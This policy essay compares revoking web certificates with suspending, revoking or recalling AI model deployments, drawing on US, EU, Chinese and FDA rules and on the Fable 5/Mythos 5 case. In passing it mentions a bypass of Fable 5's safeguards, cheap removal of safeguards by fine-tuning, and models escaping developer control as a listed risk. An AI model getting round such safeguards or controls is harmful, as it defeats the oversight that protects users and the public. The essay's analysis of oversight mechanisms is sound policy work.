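# Making revocation of AI model deployment authorizations work: lessons from web certificates

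## Certificates, deployment authorizations and the ways they end

Revocation means ending a permission or credential before it expires. On the web, the credentials are certificates, which are signed statements that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers have checked certificates since the mid-1990s, and the organizations that issue them sometimes have to revoke one, for instance because a thief has copied the website's secret key. A deployment authorization is permission, given by law, license or informal approval, to make a particular AI model available to particular users under stated conditions. The government or company that gives it may also want to revoke it later, possibly within hours. Web engineers have worked on revocation in public for about thirty years, and several of their solutions failed.

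### One visit to a website

*Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reproduces a certificate that its author had just obtained for a test website. The certificate contains the site's name and public key, a serial number, and the dates on which its validity began and ended, 21 April and 20 July 2026. It also carries the digital signature of its issuer, Let's Encrypt, which issues more website certificates than anyone else. Only the site's server should hold the private key that matches the public key.

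A browser that connects to the site receives this certificate in the opening exchange of messages. It first follows the chain of signatures through Let's Encrypt's signing certificate to a root certificate that the browser already stores. The chain usually contains three certificates, according to Chuat, Abdou and colleagues (2019), in *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust*. Cooper (2008), in the internet standard *RFC 5280 PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, sets the conditions for a valid chain. Starting from the root, these are: a root that the checker trusts must have issued the first certificate, the holder of each certificate must be the issuer of the next, and every certificate must be within its dates. The browser also compares the name in the certificate with the address the user asked for. If all these checks pass and the server can show that it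 holds the private key, the page loads. Otherwise the user sees a warning or an error page.

These checks need only the certificate, a clock and the stored list of roots. Cooper concludes that certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unprotected storage, because anyone can check the signature and dates independently.

Revocation does not fit this arrangement, because a revoked certificate looks exactly like a valid one. The issuer records the revocation separately by adding the certificate's serial number to a signed and dated certificate revocation list, and that information then has to reach the browser. Chuat and colleagues distinguish four routes. The browser can check online, the website can attach a recent statement of its certificate's status, the browser maker can send a list through software updates, or a device on the network can supply the information. Online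 checks proved unreliable, and browsers that got no response generally loaded the page anyway.

A certificate authority (CA) is an organization that issues certificates and has the duty to revoke them. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rulebook that CAs and browser makers write together, defines a relying party as the person who relies on a certificate. Under that definition, a browser maker does not become a relying party merely because its software displays certificate information. A wider definition is more useful for comparison with AI, in which a relying party is whoever acts on an authorization and could refuse to. On the web, this is the browser.

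Browsers accept certificates only from authorities on a list, which the maker of the browser or operating system keeps under rules known as a root program. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets out how an authority applies to join the list and what it must do to stay on it. Google may remove an authority that breaks the rules, or limit which of its certificates Chrome accepts. This threat gives the system much of its force. The CA/Browser Forum states that its requirements are not mandatory for certificate authorities until browser makers adopt and enforce them.

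### What an AI authorization covers

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends mainly on its weights, the numbers set by training. Developers build some safeguards into the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and place others around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. A copy of the weights does not include the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI released two models that anyone may download, and warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that businesses using them would in some cases need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its own products.

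A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tying access to risk, lists what the host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a user or discontinue the model. These powers do not extend to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. There are also intermediate forms of release, such as access for vetted researchers only.

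An enforcement point is a place where someone can actually stop a model from being used. For a hosted model, it may be a few data centers controlled by one company. For downloaded weights, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points to the platforms that distribute the files and the businesses that build on the model, since the developer no longer controls access to it.

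### Six endings for one model

Suppose a company builds a model called Heron to help hospital staff check prescriptions. An accredited testing body authorizes it for one year from 1 March. The company runs Heron on its own servers, offers it through a cloud marketplace, and supplies some hospitals with copies to run on their own machines.

If nothing goes wrong, the authorization expires on the last day of February. Nobody has to send an order, because everyone who holds a copy of the authorization can see the date. The permission ends unless the holder acts to continue it, whereas with revocation it continues until news of its end arrives. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, website certificates issued since 15 March 2026 may last at most 200 days, and browsers enforce the end date automatically. Heron would need a similar check built in, because otherwise a hospital's copy will keep running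 in March.

Suppose that in June a pharmacist finds a way of phrasing questions that makes Heron approve dangerous doses. The testing body orders a suspension, the company repairs the fault, and three weeks later the same authorization is back in force. A suspension is a revocation intended to be temporary. The certificate standard allows for this. Cooper lists a reason code called "certificateHold" and another code for taking a certificate off the revocation list when the hold ends. The public web no longer allows suspensions. The CA/Browser Forum forbids entries that mark a certificate as suspended and requires every revocation to stay on the list until after the certificate's expiry date. APNIC explains that the authority restores trust by issuing a new certificate with a new serial number.

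This rule works for the web because certificates are quick to replace. According to Zeltser (2026) in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, issuing a certificate after checking control of a domain was once a manual sale and now takes less than a minute. A new authorization for Heron might require weeks of fresh testing. An AI authority therefore has more reason than a certificate authority to want a reversible order, but the web has little recent experience of running one.

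If the repair fails, the testing body can revoke Heron's authorization. The authorization then ends regardless of its expiry date, and the company would have to apply again. For web certificates, the CA/Browser Forum requires certificate authorities to revoke within 24 hours if, for example, they have evidence that someone has stolen a site's private key, and within five days for problems such as misuse or inaccurate information in the certificate.

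Revoking the authorization changes Heron's status but doesn't determine what happens to the copies already in use. Product law distinguishes withdrawal from recall. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the European Union's AI Act, defines a withdrawal as a measure to keep an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. If Heron were withdrawn, the cloud marketplace would delist it and the company would ship no more copies, but a hospital that installed it in April could go on using it. A recall would apply to that hospital's copy, because it covers measures to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. The amended text of *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments to the Act left both definitions unchanged.

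Both definitions describe measures by their aim, so a recall that misses half the copies still counts as a recall. The Act's definition of "deployer" also excludes anyone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. If Heron's weights leaked and a hobbyist ran them at home, that copy would therefore fall outside the natural reading of "recall".

The last way an authorization can end is removal of trust in its issuer. If investigators discover that the testing body has been signing reports without running the tests, hospitals and cloud platforms stop accepting its authorizations. Heron then loses its standing along with every other model the body approved, even those with nothing wrong with them. Browser makers have removed trust in issuers repeatedly. After attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and obtained hundreds of fraudulent certificates, browsers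 stopped trusting it entirely. Zeltser describes the same sanction against Symantec, which was then one of the largest authorities in the world, and against Entrust in 2024.

Removal can also be gradual. In what Google calls a phase-out, Chrome keeps accepting certificates issued up to a cut-off date until they expire, and by default rejects any issued later. After seven of its CA certificates fell short of Chrome's policy, the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional said in a 2026 incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker that it would accept a phase-out with a cut-off at the end of 30 September 2026. It had revoked none of the seven at the time of the report. A phase-out is useful when the issuer is the problem, because Chrome can stop trusting the issuer's new certificates without the issuer revoking anything.

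### Where the comparison holds

The roles in the two systems line up as follows.

| Role | Web certificates | AI deployment authorizations |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certificate authority | Regulator, accredited testing body, or an office that gives informal approval |
| Holder | Website operator | Developer, or a business that offers the model |
| Relying party | Browser | Cloud platform, customer or device |
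| Status source | Signed revocation lists, online answers, lists pushed by browser makers | Official orders and notices; signed status records so far only as proposals |
| Public log | Certificate Transparency logs, which major browsers require | Official registers where they exist; fuller logs as proposals |
| Who disciplines the issuer | Root programs | **No settled counterpart** |

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes signed deployment certificates, each tied by a cryptographic fingerprint to the audit behind it. The issuer could suspend or revoke a certificate and would publish the change, so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same authoritative status. The design borrows openly from web certificates and their public logs. It relies on publication, however, which may not be enough. Certificate authorities published signed revocation lists from early on, but the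 problem was that browsers did not fetch them or did not act on them.

The nearest thing to a root program in AI law is the EU's notifying authority, a national body that designates and monitors the organizations that certify AI systems. It could remove Heron's dishonest testing body from its register. But where a government itself issues the authorization, nobody has the power over it that Google and Mozilla have over certificate authorities. Browser makers can drop a certificate authority because its customers can go to another one, whereas a developer whose regulator becomes careless or corrupt has no other to turn to. A cloud platform that ignores that regulator's decisions may be breaking the law.

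The relying-party row also leaves out a difference in who controls the relying party. On the web, the browser that must refuse a revoked certificate usually belongs to someone other than the website's operator. A developer that hosts its own model, however, runs the servers on which use must stop when it loses its authorization.

### Three tests of a revocation

Whether a revocation has worked, for a certificate or for a model, comes down to three tests:

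1. Does the order reach every enforcement point?
2. Does use stop there?
3. Can outsiders verify both?

A revocation order may pass one test and fail another. The revocation list that APNIC downloaded from Let's Encrypt in April 2026 gave a date for the next update nine days later. A browser relying on a stored copy could miss a new revocation for up to nine days, which is a failure of reach. A browser that tries to check, gets no reply and loads the page anyway fails to stop use, and Chuat and colleagues call this effectively equivalent to not checking at all. The web does rather well on the third test, because anyone can download a revocation list and check its signature, or set up a website with a revoked certificate and see which browsers still open it. An APNIC test of three browsers found that Safari and Firefox queried the issuer while Chrome did not.

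For a hosted model, by contrast, a revocation order may need to reach only the developer, which can switch the model off. But verification is much weaker. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and ordinary paid or free API access were generally not enough to establish that a provider was serving the same model an evaluator had tested. If outsiders cannot establish that while a model is authorized, they will also struggle to tell whether a revoked model has been withdrawn or is still being served under another name.

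## Who can approve, suspend or recall an AI model today

Heron's one-year authorization has few real counterparts. In the United States, a developer needs no federal permission to release a general-purpose AI model, although in June 2026 the government in effect chose who could use one first. The European Union also requires no prior approval for such models, but it gives regulators the power to order a model off the market later. China comes closest to requiring a permit, because a company must file a chatbot with the internet regulator before opening it to the public. A model therefore often has no authorization that an official could revoke, so stopping it requires a separate power to prohibit its use.

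### The US executive order and the release of GPT-5.6

The closest thing to a federal approval process began on 2 June 2026 with a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

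The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order does not provide for a decision at the end of the 30 days. Under section 3(c), the framework does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models, so on paper the government grants nothing that it could later revoke.

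A developer that disagrees with a designation has few ways to contest it. The order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for officials to respond, and has them share results with developers only "as appropriate".

Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected once enough companies take part. In this case, the pressure came before the agencies had finished the framework. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, initially about 20 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that it expected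 a broader release within weeks. It also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

These approvals functioned as authorizations, each covering one customer's use of one model. But the administration published no criteria for granting or revoking them, and no route of appeal. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, said the arrangement had no law, process or oversight.

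The order left OpenAI free to refuse, but the government had other powers. Earlier in June, a Commerce Department export control order had led Anthropic to take two models offline, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the denial in section 3(c) does not cover export controls. A developer deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" request would have had that example in mind.

Think tanks on the right and the left concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on the day of OpenAI's announcement. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted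 that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

By mid-September leading developers had also made voluntary commitments to be more open about their work. These commitments give the government even less to revoke, because the companies set the terms and can stop complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organizations argued in a letter to Senate leaders that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The commitments may still have some legal weight. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to check any voluntary commitment against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

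### The powers proposed in Congress

Five current proposals would give federal officials the legal power to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a "kill switch" bill on 23 July 2026, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors revised it in November. Three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November but have not yet released the bill's text.

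Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of its terms. The fifth proposal is the Ban Superintelligence Act, whose backers include Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes its permit scheme.

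| Proposal | Who could act | Power over a model | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran bill | Department of Homeland Security | Order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, such as loss of control | Up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch; up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for willful violations |
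| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Federal government | "Targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models | Civil penalties |
| Senate draft | Federal government, with the extent of its power still under discussion | Block the release of certain models | Not reported |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Grant or refuse permits for work on "advanced" AI | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

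None of the five bills was law at the start of December 2026. Any that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

Only the Ban Superintelligence Act would create a permit that officials could revoke. Its secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changes. Wilkins reports that laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced development would stop until the new agency had rules and a review process. The summary gives no procedure for revoking a permit or appealing a refusal.

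A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting certain duties, including supplying detailed information about the system's training and design, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

The other proposals leave developers free to release models until an official intervenes. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the July text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, sets out the most complete procedure for intervening. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend such a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.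 The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Suppose the Secretary decides on 1 March that action against a model can't wait for a full investigation. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the Secretary may skip the usual warning if the danger is too imminent. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it does so on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless a final order replaces it sooner. If the Secretary issues a final order on 12 April, it lasts until 11 July, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

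Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. In the example, the model could be offline for six weeks before a judge could consider whether the evidence justified stopping it. That delay would severely harm the developer if the Secretary is wrong, although waiting for a court could defeat the purpose of an emergency power. The developer can also apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

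Under the FRONTIER Act, the prohibition expires unless the Secretary renews it, so if officials miss the deadline, the developer may put the model back into service without fixing its faults. A web certificate instead gives its holder a permission that expires unless the holder renews it.

The July text would reach most of the people who matter for a hosted model. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them in the forbidden use, possibly including a cloud company. By default it also covers modified versions of the model. But a stranger running a downloaded copy independently probably isn't acting "in concert" with anyone, and so wouldn't be bound. Outsiders would have trouble checking compliance in the first weeks, because the Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congressional committees would get copies of both kinds of order within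 three days.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as trade policy, might still be able to act outside that procedure.

According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the November revision adds an Office of AI Security, broader incident reporting and penalties for near misses. It also makes federal rules a minimum for state AI laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets of that restriction.

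Unlike a power to issue orders alone, the Lieu–Moran bill would penalize a company for being unable to shut its model down, even if nobody had yet ordered it to. This addresses the second test of a revocation, whether use actually stops, before an emergency occurs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, so its reach would depend on rules the agency has yet to write.

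The SAFE AI Act has a vaguer trigger, which the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes as "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Bureau of AI also criticizes California's recommendations of 18 November as vague. They call for authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California had not enacted them, and the governor-elect planned to take them to the legislature in January. Without a defined trigger, officials would have to decide what counts as an emergency while responding to one. A threshold of 50 casualties is easier to state, but officials would still have to estimate whether a model was likely to cause that many.

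### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

The EU's AI Act already grants powers that Congress is still debating. It treats AI systems, meaning products such as Heron, differently from the general-purpose models inside them.

For some high-risk systems, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the product and issue a certificate before the company can sell it. A tool like Heron would probably need a certificate, because EU medical device law requires outside assessment for most software that informs treatment. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a certificate lasts up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, which is far longer than a website certificate lasts. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by the body's deadline. The body must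 give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal.

Most other high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, have no such certificate because their providers do the assessment themselves. To stop one, a regulator must act against the product itself under Article 79. If a national market surveillance authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or sooner if other product law sets a shorter limit. If the company does nothing, the authority can impose its own restrictions. Other member states and the Commission then usually have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute. An order from one country can therefore extend to the whole EU, but this takes longer than revoking a web certificate whose key has been stolen.

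A company must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk", but it does not have to wait for approval. Under Article 93, the Commission itself can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and Article 93 sets no fixed timetable for a decision. The provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

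These powers are too new to have a track record. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until those dates, notified bodies can suspend only the few certificates that providers have obtained early, and most action against unsafe AI products will have to rely on older product laws.

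### Filing and removal in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) regulate services that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials review the material, so in practice the filing works as permission to launch.

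The regulator can cancel a filing that a company obtained by hiding facts or submitting false documents, under the algorithm rules that govern filings. Under the Interim Measures, officials can warn a provider and order it to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Providers can seek administrative reconsideration or sue under China's general administrative law, but the order normally applies in the meantime.

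This lets Chinese officials enforce the rules at home against a known company and a registered service. They have much less control over a model whose developer has published the weights. The Interim Measures exclude research and development that does not serve the public in China, and a foreign business running a downloaded Chinese model does not have to file there.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

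Medical regulators have longer experience of approving AI products and then dealing with faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 950 AI-enabled medical devices by November 2024. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched these devices with FDA recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or about 6% of those authorized. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

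The early timing suggests that approval failed to catch faults that ordinary use soon revealed. Many devices reach the US market because they are similar enough to an earlier device, a route that often requires no new trial on patients. Lee and colleagues also found an association between recalls and a lack of clinical validation. But their figures can't show what share of devices are faulty, because faults in little-used devices may go undiscovered and careful manufacturers may report more problems than careless ones.

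An FDA recall usually leaves the device's authorization in place. The agency counts corrections as recalls, so a manufacturer can carry out a recall by repairing software in hospitals, without removing any devices. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. The FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and the manufacturer can then request a hearing. Under such a system, the company would probably correct Heron's dosage fault under the existing authorization, and the regulator would revoke that authorization only if the company could not or would not fix the fault.

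FDA guidelines also provide for "effectiveness checks" on recalls, in which the company contacts the hospitals and distributors that received the product to confirm that they got the notice and acted on it. Depending on the danger, the checks may cover every recipient, a sample or none. They are possible because manufacturers keep records of where their devices went. A company that supplies Heron to 40 hospitals could keep similar records, but the publisher of a freely downloadable model has no list of everyone who has it.

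### Arguments for and against licensing

Supporters of licensing want developers to prove that a model is acceptably safe before people depend on it. This burden of proof matters greatly when information is scarce, because officials using an emergency power have to find the danger first, and the best evidence is often inside the company. Under licensing, a developer can't deploy a model if it withholds its test results. In their letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers don't go as far as demanding a license, but they call for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits because companies have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models.

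A license could also set the grounds, deadline and appeal process for its withdrawal in advance. The medical device figures support a modest version of this argument. They show that a regulator can keep track of hundreds of AI products and handle faults after approval, but that approval alone does not make those products safe.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that although the June order rules out an "FDA for AI", it sets up the main thing a mandatory licensing system would need, a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, and keeping it secret would be hard to defend if a developer's right to sell a product depended on the result.

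The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that licensing gives the government too much leverage. If a company can't earn revenue from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety. The institute worries that they would use this power to restrict speech. A U.S. licensing law would also face First Amendment challenges, since courts have treated some computer code as protected speech. Licensing could favor large companies too, which can more easily afford months of testing and delay.

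The government has this leverage even without a licensing law. In June 2026, the administration chose OpenAI's first customers without a statute or published criteria. Axios' *AI+ Government* described such interventions that month as a "shadow AI policy" that creates major uncertainty for the industry. A published license with a right of appeal would protect developers better than that, but it would also give officials a say over every covered release, including those with no sign of danger. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would limit their power to orders based on a stated risk.

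The choice between requiring a license in advance and relying on emergency powers afterward depends largely on which mistake is easier to undo. A developer can switch off a hosted model when ordered to, so a fast emergency power with quick review could handle most cases without a license. The argument for requiring permission in advance is strongest for releasing the weights of a highly capable model, because an order issued afterward cannot retrieve the copies.

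## What an authorization must identify

A license, suspension order or recall applies only to what it names. Web certificates carry identifiers that software can compare exactly, so a browser can reliably check whether a certificate is on a revocation list. AI models have no agreed equivalent. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order against the developer Anthropic as naming "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", which are two product names for one set of weights.

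### The three identifiers in a certificate

The issuer's name and the serial number together identify a single certificate, because under the standard that Cooper edited, an issuer may not use the same number twice. The domain name identifies the website, and the public key identifies the server that holds the matching private key.

These identifiers serve different purposes. Suppose a shop uses one key for two certificates, one for its main site and one for its payment site, and a thief copies the private key. If the issuer revokes only the first certificate, the thief can still impersonate the payment site. The issuer has to find and revoke every certificate that contains the matching public key, which it can do because keys can be compared for an exact match.

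An AI authority could easily give each authorization a serial number, but it would be harder to describe what the authorization covers precisely enough for a cloud platform or an inspector to recognize it.

### Four ways to identify a model

The simplest identifier is the product name. Customers know it, and if an order uses it, the developer of a hosted model can comply by refusing requests for that name. But the developer controls the name. The company behind Heron, the imaginary prescription checker, could give that name to a different model or sell the same model under a new name.

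A second candidate is a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that a program computes from the weight file. Anyone who runs the program on an identical file gets the same string. Changing even one bit produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches a given hash.

Hashing is practical even for large models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the files of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, took about one second on a powerful server. Hashing the largest version, with 405 billion weights, took 32 minutes. A hospital could therefore hash its copy of Heron and check the result against a list of revoked hashes.

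A hash can identify only exact copies of a model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, adjusts some or all of the weights. Compression often stores each weight with fewer digits, so that 0.73418 might become 0.73. Either change produces a new hash, although the model may keep most of its abilities. Converting the files to another format also changes the hash, even though the weights stay the same. Exact matching works for web keys because a stolen private key doesn't work with an altered public key, but an altered model can be just as useful as the original.

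An authority could instead identify the weights together with their safeguards, because the same weights may be acceptable behind a filter and dangerous without one. The broadest option is to identify the whole deployed configuration. *AI Deployment Authorisation* does this by defining a deployment as a combination of the model, its data, the actions it can take, human supervision, technical controls and intended use. An auditor would need to examine all of these, but any of them can change from one week to the next.

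### What each identifier would have revoked

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the models on 9 June, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations with the same underlying weights. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of trusted partners. The main difference was Fable 5's classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the classifiers flagged. The Fable 5 that customers used therefore included a second large model, which answered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

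The Commerce Department issued its order after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order could have identified its target in any of four ways.

| Identifier in the order | What the order would have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Fable 5" | Everything sold as Fable 5, even after a repair | Mythos 5, and the same weights under a new name |
| Hash of the weights | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together | Fine-tuned or compressed versions of either |
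| Weights plus safeguards | Fable 5 with its original classifiers | Mythos 5, and Fable 5 after any change to a classifier |
| Whole configuration | One service for one group of users | Mythos 5, and Fable 5 after any change, including a new fallback model |

The department covered both configurations by using both names, but people still disagreed about how many models that was. Four members of Congress who questioned the action gave both names in the heading of their letter, but wrote that the action "concerned a single AI model" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

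Anthropic's names were not fully consistent either. It planned a third configuration, for biologists, with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones in place. The launch announcement calls this configuration Fable 5 in one place and describes it as a form of access to Mythos 5 in another. An order against "Fable 5" alone would have left it unclear whether the biologists had to stop using it.

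The names did allow officials to treat the two configurations differently. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a letter of 26 June lifted the license requirement for "the Claude Mythos 5 Model", but only for organizations listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5. The configuration with fewer safeguards came back first because the department trusted the people who would use it. Officials could not have expressed that decision with a hash of the weights, and they also had to identify the users in the authorization.

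The word "model" was also ambiguous. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the order might have controlled. If it covered only the weights, it would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers. If it covered dangerous outputs, its effect would have depended on how well Anthropic's filters worked. If it covered any use of the running model, it would have affected every foreign user. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.

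Weights and safeguards can be hard to separate as well. The first version of the Fable 5 system card, which Willison (2026) quoted the day after launch, described a hidden safeguard against using the model to build rival frontier models. It could work by changing the user's prompt, by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, or by training a small number of weights. With the second method, and often with the third, the original weights file and its hash stay the same while the model behaves differently. Within two days, Anthropic replaced this design with a visible switch to an Opus model.

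An authority should record several identifiers and state which of them a revocation covers. If investigators find a hidden flaw in Heron's weights, the order should name the weights' hash and also cover any model derived from them, whatever its hash. If the fault is in one classifier, the order can name only the configurations that depend on it. Covering derived models makes an order harder to enforce, because someone has to establish where a suspicious file came from. But if the order listed only hashes, anyone could evade it by compressing the model, which changes the hash.

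### Whether a new classifier needs a new approval

The product called Fable 5 changed repeatedly in its first two months. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique behind the order in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the biology classifier in August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. By then the fallback model was Opus 5. The name changed only in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again two configurations of one model.

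Existing laws give little guidance on when such a change should count as a new deployment. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EU guidelines on general-purpose models, explains that later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning usually takes far less, so the threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

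In the EU, a developer's duties continue even if the model's identity is unchanged. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the EU's code of practice has developers repeat their systemic risk assessment before they update the model's report. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer that replaced a classifier could argue that it had not modified the model at all.

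Requiring a new approval for every change would have forced Anthropic to keep a known weakness in place while it waited for permission to fix it. But if developers could make any change without approval, one could win approval with strict safeguards and then loosen them. An authority could let stricter safeguards take effect at once and require tests before looser ones. However, a retrained classifier may become stricter about some requests and looser about others, and only testing will show which.

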